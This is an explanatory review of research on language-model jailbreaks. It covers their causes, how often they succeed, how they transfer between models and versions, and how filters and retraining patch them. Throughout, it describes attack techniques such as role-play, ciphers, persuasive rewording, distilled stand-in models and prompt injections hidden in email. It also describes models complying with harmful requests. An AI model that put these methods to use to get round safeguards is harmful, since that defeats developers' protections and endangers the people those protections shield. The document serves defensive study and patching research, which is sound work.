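*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and some inputs put these aims in conflict, so that refusing would go against the rest of the training. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some requests that it never learned to refuse. The bookshop's chatbot would have this problem if its safety training covered plain questions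 about the ending but no puzzles.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by using them to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time. For each of 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own red-teaming, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The three best attacks together succeeded on 96% of 317 new requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. When they reversed the instructions in one of the simpler attacks, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero, which is decent evidence that the attack worked for the reason they gave.

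Both causes suggest a large supply of jailbreaks. The strongest attacks combined several simple ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of simple attacks. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other attacks still broke it on all 32 harmful requests. (It also refused a harmless request with the same role-play wording, so the fix was too broad.) Some attacks that worked on GPT-4 failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo because it couldn't understand them. A more capable model can therefore have new flaws, just as a browser with new features can.

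Those success rates are out of date, since Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations have held up better. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traces one kind of jailbreak to a conflict between a model's tendency to continue text and its safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining techniques a model can resist one at a time provide support for mismatched generalisation.

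Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give a mathematical reason to expect weak spots. Ideally, whether a model refuses would depend only on its estimate of how harmful the request is. They study small changes to an input that leave this estimate the same but still push the model towards answering. Such changes can arise from several parts of a standard network, including the steps that rescale signals and carry them forward. The network's main computational parts would have to cancel all these effects while still producing useful answers to harmless requests, so Chen and colleagues expect a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

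Their result, though, assumes that an input is a set of numbers that an attacker can adjust by tiny amounts. A user can only type words, and a tiny adjustment may not correspond to any text. The result therefore suggests that weak spots are common but doesn't show how many of them anyone could use.

### Fragile patterns in pictures

Image recognition has had a similar problem for longer. Since about 2013, researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are typically pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a recognition program mislabel them. Many researchers treated them as oddities that better training would remove.

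In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the programs were detecting something real. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, altered each one slightly so that a program put it in the wrong class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new program only on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones.

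The new program got 63.3% of the ordinary pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, every dog received the same wrong label, so recognisable dog features led to the wrong answer, but the program still got 43.7% right. The slight alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to tell real cats from real dogs, even though people can't see them and a small change can reverse them.

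If this is right, adversarial examples are plentiful because fragile patterns are everywhere in the data and training encourages programs to use them. Many adversarial examples would then share one cause. Ilyas and colleagues made another version of the photographs that kept mainly the patterns used by a program already trained to resist such attacks. A new program trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was much harder to fool. Changing the data removed flaws that nobody had found, as rewriting a component in Rust does.

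Other researchers dispute how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are as useful as ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues also allowed for other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit fragile patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular trained network.

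Jailbreaks may also be a mixture of the two. Chang and colleagues compared 150 small language models, built from 25 collections of training text with three separate training runs on each. Vulnerabilities correlated at 0.811 between models from different runs on the same text, and at 0.779 between models trained on different text. The models therefore share much of the pattern, as we would expect if it came from language or from their shared safety training. Most of the rest depended on the particular run. Even repeating a run with the same starting numbers and data order raised the correlation only to 0.844.

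The training text mattered more for how often a model gave in to jailbreaks. It accounted for about half of the variation between models, though that estimate is very uncertain. Chance in training seems to affect which jailbreaks work more than it affects how many work. If so, a developer who trains a replacement model from scratch may remove some old jailbreaks but introduce new ones. The largest of these models had about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so commercial models may differ.

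Wei and colleagues pointed out that the comparison with pictures is limited, because an adversarial picture makes a program give a wrong answer, while a jailbreak gets a model to use an ability it has.

### A proof that some prompt will work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well. Before any prompt, the bad source has weight α, which safety training may have made tiny.

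Each sentence of the prompt changes the weights, much as each sentence of an anonymous letter changes the odds on who wrote it. A sentence that is far more typical of the bad source gives that source more weight in what the model writes next. If each such sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β, then a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The logarithms are natural ones, and ε is how close the model's behaviour has to come to that of the bad source, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose that α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 2.4, so three sentences will do. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 0.7 of a sentence. (Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for the behaviours they measured in Llama models.)

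The theorem's assumptions are stronger than they may look. The bad source must keep behaving badly whatever the prompt, and it must stay distinguishable from the good one however much text comes before. A small chance of a bad answer doesn't guarantee either condition. If a model gives one bad answer in a million by accident, there may be no lasting bad source for a prompt to strengthen. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, while a dangerous project needs long, correct answers.

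The proof also doesn't show that an attacker could find the prompt. It constructs the prompt by drawing text from the bad source, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge nobody can separate from a real model. They used a substitute instead, a copy of Llama 2 that they trained to behave badly, and a few sentences of its text were enough to bring out traits such as disagreeableness in the original. But Llama 2 is free to download. If a developer keeps its model private, an attacker might have to use a poorer substitute or search by trial and error, and the theorem puts no limit on how long that would take. The proof that the world's software has infinitely many flaws likewise tells us little about the effort needed to find them.

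The theorem doesn't imply that a separate filter must fail either. Wolf and colleagues consider a related defence, in which the model writes n answers and the user sees only the best-behaved one. This lengthens the required prompt by only log(n)/β, which is about 0.7 of a sentence for a thousand answers in the example above. But the user always sees one of the answers, even if all of them are bad, whereas a classifier can block every answer or the prompt itself. Prompts made up of badly behaved sentences might not be hard to recognise.

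### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates how likely prompts are to work, rather than whether a working one exists. For each test query, the researchers use the probabilities the model assigns to words to calculate its chance of giving a particular harmful answer, so they don't have to wait for the answer to appear. They then extrapolate from the ten queries with the highest chances to a much larger number of queries.

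Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance (10^-6) of getting the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10^-4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

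The researchers tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance 72% of the time, and 86% when 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

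Those figures are for one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted any answer that contained the key information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would work more than half the time.

These results suggest that jailbreaks are dense, at least if we count each wording separately. Many queries had a small chance of working, and the highest chance among them rose fairly regularly as the number of queries grew. If only a few isolated queries could work, most would have practically no chance and a handful would do well. In the example above, blocking the most effective of the 100,000 queries would achieve little, because about ten of them have a chance of at least one in 460. An attacker who sent one of those queries a thousand times would have about an 89% chance of at least one success.

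The results are much weaker evidence about the number of techniques than about the number of wordings. One language model wrote all the queries about each substance from the same general instruction, so they were probably variations on a few themes. A fix for a whole theme might make all its queries less likely to succeed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts from 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, so it too mostly provides evidence about wordings. The 2025 forecasts also leave out attackers who learn from a model's refusals and change their approach, and these attackers could find jailbreaks sooner than the trend predicts.

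### Many wordings, few causes?

The best evidence that jailbreaks are sparse comes from studying models' internal activity. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, recorded how this activity changed in four small chat models when they added a jailbreak to a harmful request. They averaged the change for each type of jailbreak, then subtracted that average while the model answered requests using other types of jailbreak that had previously worked. Between 0% and 14% of these jailbreaks still worked, depending on the model and on which type's average they subtracted. Subtracting a random change of the same size left 57% to 71% working.

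A correction built from one type of jailbreak thus stopped others that looked nothing like it, including strings of apparent gibberish. This suggests that at least some types share a cause. *JailbreakLens* (2024) suggests that different types all make the model treat a harmful request as safe. Ball and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks usually lowered the model's internal signal of harmfulness, but the size of the drop didn't clearly predict how well a jailbreak worked. Jailbreaks may also carry over between models more easily when the models represent ordinary prompts in similar ways, according to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

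But jailbreaks could have different causes and still share a last step. Subtracting the average change may simply make the model more likely to refuse, which would stop jailbreaks whatever their cause.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) partly supports this view. The researchers trained simple detectors on a model's internal activity during nine types of attack and tested them on a tenth type. The detectors were typically less than 70% accurate, and often worse than guessing, so the attacks seem to differ a good deal in how they start. But defenders may only need to guard the last step, which the attacks share. A patch there could stop many jailbreaks that nobody has found, provided it doesn't also make the model refuse too many harmless requests.

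Defenders can also check the answer instead of the request. The bookshop's customers could disguise their question as a quiz or a crossword, but the answer would still have to contain the murderer's name. A filter that looked for the name would stop all these tricks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Similarly, attackers can ask about a dangerous subject in countless ways, but they need usable instructions back. If a classifier can recognise those instructions, few jailbreaks may work on the model and classifier together, even if a vast number work on the model alone.

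Wei and colleagues doubted that a simple filter could do this, because a model may be able to write an answer in a form that a less capable filter can't read. They argued that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. A customer could also ask for the murderer's name one letter at a time.

How well a classifier can block harmful answers probably depends on the subject. Detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon have few innocent uses, so a classifier can block them without blocking many legitimate requests. In cybersecurity, the same explanation of a flaw can help an attacker exploit it or an engineer fix it, and the answer alone may not show which of them asked.

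## Do jailbreaks carry over to other models and later versions?

If many jailbreaks share a few causes, a jailbreak found on one model should often work on others. Researchers call this transfer. The bookshop's crossword trick might also work on a rival shop's chatbot, on the newer model the bookshop installs next year, or on the bookshop's current model after the owner tells it to talk like a Victorian detective.

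If a jailbreak found in one model also works on a rival developer's model, that suggests the flaw comes from something the models share, such as similar training text, rather than from one developer's mistake. If it works on a later version of the same model, that suggests neither patches nor retraining removed the flaw. Failures are harder to interpret, because a jailbreak can stop working for superficial reasons. For example, telling a model to talk like a detective could make a jailbreak fail without changing the model's weights or repairing the flaw.

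### What makes a jailbreak transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 publicly downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. These details come from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, the first version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

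A jailbreak's strength on its original model was the average score of that model's ten answers. It counted as a success on a second model if at least one of that model's ten answers scored 0.5 or higher. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1, so someone who tried each prompt once could easily have recorded a failure where a second try would have worked.

To measure how similar two models were, the team gave both of them 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded their internal activity at the end of each one. For each model, they listed the 100 other instructions that produced the most similar activity to a given instruction. They divided the number of entries the two models' lists shared by the number that appeared on either list. If two lists of 100 share 50 entries, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. Scores above 0.5 were rare. Because the instructions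 were harmless, the score doesn't directly depend on how either model refuses.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Prediction was never poor for very similar pairs, and it was also good for some dissimilar ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. These results don't show what share of jailbreaks carried over, because strength on one model could predict success on the other even if only the few strongest jailbreaks worked on both.

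Similar models also tend to come from the same developer, so their shared safety training might explain the result. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more alike through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). They did this with three pairs from different families, training the students on the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included the students' own refusals, to preserve their ability to refuse, but none of the teachers' answers to harmful requests.

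In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher than before, both for the fixed set of prompts and for new attacks made against the student. An attacker could therefore build a better stand-in for a private model using only its harmless answers.

The experiment is decent evidence that similarity causes transfer, since the students learned nothing directly about what their teachers refuse. But it covers only three pairs, each trained once. The refusal practice may also have made the students harder to break. In that case, only the more powerful jailbreaks would still have counted as strong on them, and those probably transfer better regardless of similarity.

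Some kinds of jailbreak transfer more than others. The later version of the paper reports that jailbreaks that give the model a character to play transferred far more often than ones that put the request in a cipher. Image jailbreaks hardly transfer between models that accept images. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* suggests this is because text enters different models in much the same form, while each model converts images into its own internal code. If models share a set of jailbreaks, most of them are probably in ordinary language.

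### A small model as an alarm

Defenders can use transfer too. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) first pass each prompt to a tiny model, which writes 20 draft answers. A classifier checks the drafts, and if it flags more than three as unsafe, the system refuses the request without sending it to the large model.

Harmless prompts almost never led the tiny model to write anything unsafe, so even a few unsafe drafts suggest that a prompt is a jailbreak. The method can catch unreported jailbreaks, as long as they also work on the tiny model some of the time.

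The drafts reduced the share of attacks that got through by an average of 32.4% compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for one automated attack method but less than 8% for another. The average reduction was 17.38% compared with a classifier that also read the large model's answer, but results varied so much between tests that this average is a poor guide to any single test. The system let through 98% of harmless prompts, about the same as the other two classifiers.

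Cai and colleagues tested older open models, and their tiny models had 125 or 135 million parameters. A jailbreak that works on a leading model today may be too complicated for such a small model to follow, and then the alarm would not go off. An attacker who knew about the alarm could also look for prompts that affect only the large model. Cai and colleagues think this would be difficult because the two models divide text into different units.

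### Attacks that beat the strongest models

Public competitions provide data on whether attacks transfer between commercial models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something a model reads while it works for a user, such as an email or a web page. They differ from ordinary jailbreaks because the user is the victim, but they also get a model to do what its developer trained it not to do. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the organisers reran 2,679 of those on all 13 models and two others.

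Attacks that had succeeded against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, transferred best. There were 44 of them, and they worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on the less resistant models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

Those rates should be compared with how often an attack works again on the same model, because an attack that works once may fail on the next try. When the organisers reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models where they had first succeeded, at least half worked again. An attack that worked on Opus 4.5 may therefore have been almost as likely to work on another company's model as to work again on Opus 4.5.

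One explanation is that a weaker model has most of a stronger model's flaws plus many of its own. If so, an attacker who practised on a free model such as Qwen3 VL would have learned little about breaking Opus 4.5, while anyone who could break Opus 4.5 would have had a good chance against the other models. However, some of the transfer may be an artefact of the competition, because competitors could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others.

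*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar pattern from an earlier competition, in which almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models with direct jailbreaks as well as prompt injections. Models from the same developer also tended to have the same weaknesses, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The selected attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

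### The same model with different instructions

Companies that build services on a language model usually give it their own system prompt. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether this affects jailbreaks. They used three methods to build attacks on seven small open models in their default state, then ran the same attacks after giving the models one of five personalities. The personality descriptions weren't meant to affect safety. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request in every state.

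In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and method, the attack worked more often in at least one of the five other states than in the default. We would expect 17 or 18 even if the default were no different from the other states, because it would then have the highest success rate about one time in six. Some of the differences were also only a single request out of 50.

The largest changes are better evidence. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58% when the model had a conscientious personality. Another attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% in another state. Park and colleagues also tested 15 everyday roles that people had shared online. By default, 14% of the attacks succeeded on the model they used. The philosophy tutor role raised that rate by 50 percentage points, and the performance engineer role lowered it by 10.

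These instructions probably move the model closer to refusing or further from it, so that the same jailbreak succeeds in one state and fails in another, rather than giving the model different flaws. Park and colleagues trained a simple detector to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones using one model's internal activity just before it answered. The detector's average reading in each of the six states had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rate in that state, which supports this explanation. But six states are very few for a correlation, and the correlation fell to 0.61 when they applied the detector to the everyday roles.

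The number of jailbreaks that work on a model depends partly on its instructions. A developer who tests a patch only with the default instructions could easily conclude that a jailbreak is gone when it still works in a customer's chatbot with different instructions. A new version can also look safer than the old one just because its default instructions have changed.

### Old jailbreaks on new versions

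Early jailbreaks could last for months. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. Some succeeded in 95% of attempts against the models then behind ChatGPT, and the oldest of these highly effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI had taken countermeasures, but people could get around them by rewording a prompt. Patching had therefore missed some well-known jailbreaks, but these examples aren't evidence of how long a typical one lasted, because they exclude prompts that had stopped working.

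The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues offers a more recent comparison. One of its two extra models was Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 2,679 attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because the organisers had chosen some of the attacks for their success against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none for their success against Gemini 3 Pro.

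We can put a limit on that bias. The organisers took at most nine attacks per model in each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked again on the old version and none worked on the new one, leaving them out would still give success rates of about 36% on the old version and 19% on the new one. Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems to resist many attacks that would have worked on its predecessor, but many still succeed.

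Tests in *SoK* (2026), a survey of models' resistance to jailbreaks, also suggest that newer models resist jailbreaks better. Developers might have trained their models on a well-known set of test requests, so the researchers compared results on that set with results on requests the models were very unlikely to have seen. Newer models improved by 40.2% on the well-known set and by 36.0% on the other requests, so memorising the test can explain only a small part of the gain.

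Rerunning old jailbreaks on a retrained model can't reveal new ones. Suppose a model has 100 jailbreaks, and retraining removes 70 of them but creates 60 others. Rerunning the original 100 would suggest a large improvement, because only 30 still work, but the model now has 90 jailbreaks and is hardly safer against someone who starts a new search.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had an attacking model write new jailbreaks for the same 7,826 harmful requests against three Anthropic models. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful. The columns run from the oldest model to the newest.

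| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, such as old role-plays and ciphers | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated search that uses the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The old templates had almost stopped working on the two models they were tested on. Someone who tested only those templates would have concluded that jailbreaks were nearly gone. Against new attacks written for the test, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 did worse than both.

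The three models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 sometimes complied with technical requests such as writing ransomware, which both Fable models almost always refused. Fable 5.1 complied with 45.6% of the persuasive rewordings about psychological manipulation. If Fable 5.1 had simply inherited its predecessor's flaws, we would expect the two to fail on more of the same subjects.

Fable 5.1 may not be easier to break than Fable 5, however, because Franco used a newer attacking model against it. A better attacker would probably have had more success against Fable 5 as well. The success rate for persuasive rewordings rose 18-fold, while the rate for repeated search rose by only about three quarters, which suggests that Fable 5.1 is particularly weak against persuasion. But a more skilful attacker could also produce this difference, if writing skill helps most when the attacker gets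 only one try. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would help settle this.

No independent group appears to have published a controlled comparison of successive versions of a commercial model. Testers would need to run the same jailbreaks several times on both versions, under the same range of instructions. Rerunning them on the old version would show how often a jailbreak fails by chance. Testers would also need to search both versions for new jailbreaks, using the same attacker and effort. Without such controls, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns, it is hard to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the test.

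### How an update can add flaws

A new version often starts from an old one, so it can inherit its flaws. *One Leak Away* (2025) predicted whether a jailbreak would carry over from a model to others made by training it further, using only the original model's internal activity. The predictions were about 75% accurate or more for models descended from Llama 2. Further training evidently leaves much of the original's behaviour in place, including some of its weaknesses.

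An update can also add flaws, as new code can in ordinary software. Wei and colleagues found with GPT-4 that a more capable model can follow more complicated prompts, including jailbreaks that would have confused its predecessor.

New kinds of input give attackers new ways to reach a model. An agent that reads email can receive instructions hidden in somebody else's message, while a chatbot that only talks to its user can't. In the 2025 competition, attacks through such outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap appeared in all three categories of harm where people tried both methods. Attackers can also use pictures, and since each model converts pictures differently, a patch for one model's picture jailbreaks may do little to protect another model.

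Retraining can create flaws even if the model gains no new abilities, because chance partly determines which jailbreak prompts work, as the experiment with identically trained small models suggested.

### Is high transfer bad news?

If jailbreaks often transfer between models, developers may be blocking particular wordings without fixing the causes their models share. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If nine models fail in the same way, their developers have probably all missed the same weakness. Patching one model also leaves the attack usable against the other eight.

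Angell and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks exploit something models have in common rather than many separate quirks. If so, a fix aimed at that shared weakness could protect many models at once.

Transfer rates don't distinguish between these views, because both predict that jailbreaks will carry over. It is more informative that some models resist attacks that work on others. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks in the pool came from Opus 4.5, so nearly all the rest had beaten some other model, but just 2.5% of the pool worked on Opus 4.5. Anthropic had evidently found a way to stop most of the attacks that worked elsewhere, so shared flaws can be fixed. This doesn't show that Anthropic removed the underlying causes, since the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model.

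Removing the causes of transfer from inside a model may be difficult. Angell and colleagues used harmless instructions to measure how similar models are, and the models may be similar because they have all learned the same useful things about language. A developer who made a model represent ordinary text completely differently would risk making it less useful. Angell and colleagues recommend putting more effort into separate classifiers instead.

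If jailbreaks transfer, developers also gain from seeing attacks on each other's models. The competition's organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on the freely downloadable ones. Only the British and American government institutes that test AI received the full set. A company with a weaker model therefore didn't receive the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, even though at least 44% of them worked on its own model. Wider sharing would let more companies fix those flaws, but it would also make leaks more likely, and a leaked attack is more useful to an attacker if it works on nearly every model than if it works on only one.

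## Does a fix for one jailbreak stop the next?

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak usually has only a few working examples of it. Blocking those prompts is easy, but the next attacker will use different words, so the fix also needs to stop jailbreaks the developer hasn't seen. Patch generalisation is how well a fix does this. A fix that generalises well removes a large share of the remaining jailbreaks, but if fixes generalise badly, a developer can keep patching for years without making the next jailbreak much harder to find.

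### From a report to a patch

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a filter for other companies' chatbots. The filter is a small language model that reads a request or a single exchange and labels it harmful or harmless. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor uses an attack the filter missed to produce a new version of the filter, mostly without human help.

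Staff first confirm that the filter has failed and collect at least 30 examples of the new threat. If the threat is a new way to disguise requests, language models identify what the examples have in common and apply the same disguise to other requests to produce about 4,000 training examples. Half of these are harmless, because a filter trained only on harmful requests in that disguise might learn to block every request that uses it.

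Another part of the system checks the examples for mistakes and then tests the current filter on each one eight times. It keeps every example that the filter got wrong or was unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. Sangfor trains a fresh filter on these examples together with those from earlier rounds. It can deploy the new version only if the filter's F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 falls both when a filter misses harmful requests and when it blocks harmless ones. A version that falls short gets further training or a new batch of examples, and after two failures people take over.

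From April to June 2026, this system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that is rare in AI models' training data, so the models that wrote the training examples for the fix wrote poor ones. A fix built this way is limited by how well the developer can imitate the attack.

Developers can similarly train the chatbot itself to refuse the generated jailbreaks. They then have to check that the training hasn't damaged its other abilities.

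### One example of each attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built the first benchmark for this kind of patching. They used six known attack strategies against GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each behind a filter that read the user's prompts. The strategies ranged from requests in code to conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually.

The defender saw as little as one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants of it, aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using this material:

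- Search each prompt for text patterns taken from the jailbreaks.
- Train the filter further on the jailbreaks and on harmless prompts.
- Convert each prompt to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a simple classifier on those lists.
- Show the filter the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new prompt.
- Add a reminder to the user's prompt that steers the chatbot away from complying.

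Training the filter worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average. Peng and colleagues then tried altered versions of the six strategies, such as requests written in a code that had not appeared in the training examples. The trained filter cut their success rate by 93.6%.

Of 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have succeeded before the fix, about 4 of the familiar ones and 64 of the altered ones would still succeed after it. An attacker who finds a jailbreak blocked will probably alter it, so the 93.6% figure for altered attacks is the better guide to what a patch achieves. Even that figure may be too high, because Peng and colleagues chose the alterations in advance and nobody was trying to get round the new filter.

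The size of the gap depended on the method. Text patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they lost far more of their effect when the attacks changed. A trained filter can learn something more general than the wording a pattern matches, and the generated variants helped it do so. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter on the original examples alone, about 12% of all the attacks still worked, compared with 1.3% when they added the full set of variants.

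The filter had trained on all six strategies in the benchmark, so the altered attacks that Peng and colleagues call "out-of-distribution" were new variants of strategies it had already seen. In the bookshop, the 93.6% would measure how well a fix for crosswords also stops crosswords in French, but not whether it stops a customer who gets the ending without any puzzle.

### When the next jailbreak uses another technique

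Sangfor's records come closer to answering that, because Ming and colleagues tested every version of the filter on all six threats in their study, including those it had not yet been trained on. Three were disguises, and three were kinds of harmful content that the original filter didn't cover. The table lists them in the order Sangfor fixed them.

| F1 score out of 100 | Original filter | Just before its own fix | After its own fix |
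|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Sangfor addressed mathematical notation last, after fixing the other five threats. Those five fixes together raised the filter's score on mathematical notation by 11 points, and the dedicated fix raised it by another 28. Across the last five rows, earlier fixes added about 7 points on average and the dedicated fix about 36. Earlier fixes therefore help a little with the next threat, but not nearly enough to replace a dedicated fix.

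The fixes generalised much better to other attacks that used the same technique. Ming and colleagues also tested the filter on other researchers' published attacks, which used the same three disguises but were not used to train it. Just after the relevant fix, the filter scored 94 on the classical Chinese attack, 98 on the role-play attack and 92 on the mathematical one, at most 5 points lower than on Sangfor's own examples.

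A fix can raise a filter's score without stopping more jailbreaks, by blocking fewer harmless requests. The original filter already caught 97% of harmful role-play requests, but it also blocked 67% of harmless ones. The fix cut the share of harmless requests blocked to under 2% and left the share of harmful requests caught almost unchanged. For gambling, the fix raised the share of harmful requests caught from 43% to 99%.

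*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports more hopeful results against new attack techniques. The researchers left some attack methods out of the first round of training, then tested the defence against them. When a separate filter guarded the model, these attacks succeeded about 1% of the time or less on all three models tested. When the defence steered the model instead, they succeeded between 4% and 13% of the time, and further training that covered them cut this to between 1% and 2%. However, on one model the attacks left out of training succeeded less often than those included in it (6% compared with 13%). The omitted methods may have been weaker, in which case their low success rates would be weak evidence that the defence generalises.

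A developer also has to notice a new jailbreak before fixing it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that flags prompts unlike its training data and then trains on them. It typically needed only two updates to adapt to a new kind of attack, although some kinds took up to 38. When Ming and colleagues tested it on Sangfor's six threats, it flagged no prompts from the two misinformation threats because they looked like ordinary text, so it never learned to block them.

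### Training against an attacker that learns

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model instead of waiting for reports, and train it to resist whatever works. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, did this with two language models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker started with strategies from ten research papers and learned from its successes and failures. The researchers then trained the defender, which already had strong protection, to refuse the attacks that had worked.

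They tested both models on 100 harmful requests not used in training and counted a model as jailbroken on a request if any of eight attempts succeeded.

| Stage | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| Attacker before learning | 55% |
| Attacker after learning | 73% |
| Same attacker after the first fix | 4% |
| Attacker after learning again | 9% |
| Same attacker after the second fix | 7% |

The first fix worked very well against this attacker, which regained little of its earlier success after a second round of learning. The second fix changed the result by only two requests in 100, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues had limited computing power and stopped after two rounds, so the attacker was never trained against the final defender. A longer search might have succeeded on more requests.

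The successful attacks also changed. Fiction and role-play were the largest group in the first round, at about a quarter of successful strategies, but made up less than 5% in the second. Neutral technical language and indirect questions replaced them. The fix evidently weakened one technique, and the attacker switched to others.

Wang and colleagues also tried five published attacks that they had left out of training. Four of these had hardly worked on the original defender, so their results are little evidence about the fixes. The fifth succeeded every time at first, 96% of the time after the first fix and 38% after the second. The first fix had cut the learning attacker's success from 73% to 4%, but it barely affected this attack, which had not been used to build it. However, the figures for the fifth attack come from a rule-based check. A language model judged that the original defender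 had already resisted most of these attempts.

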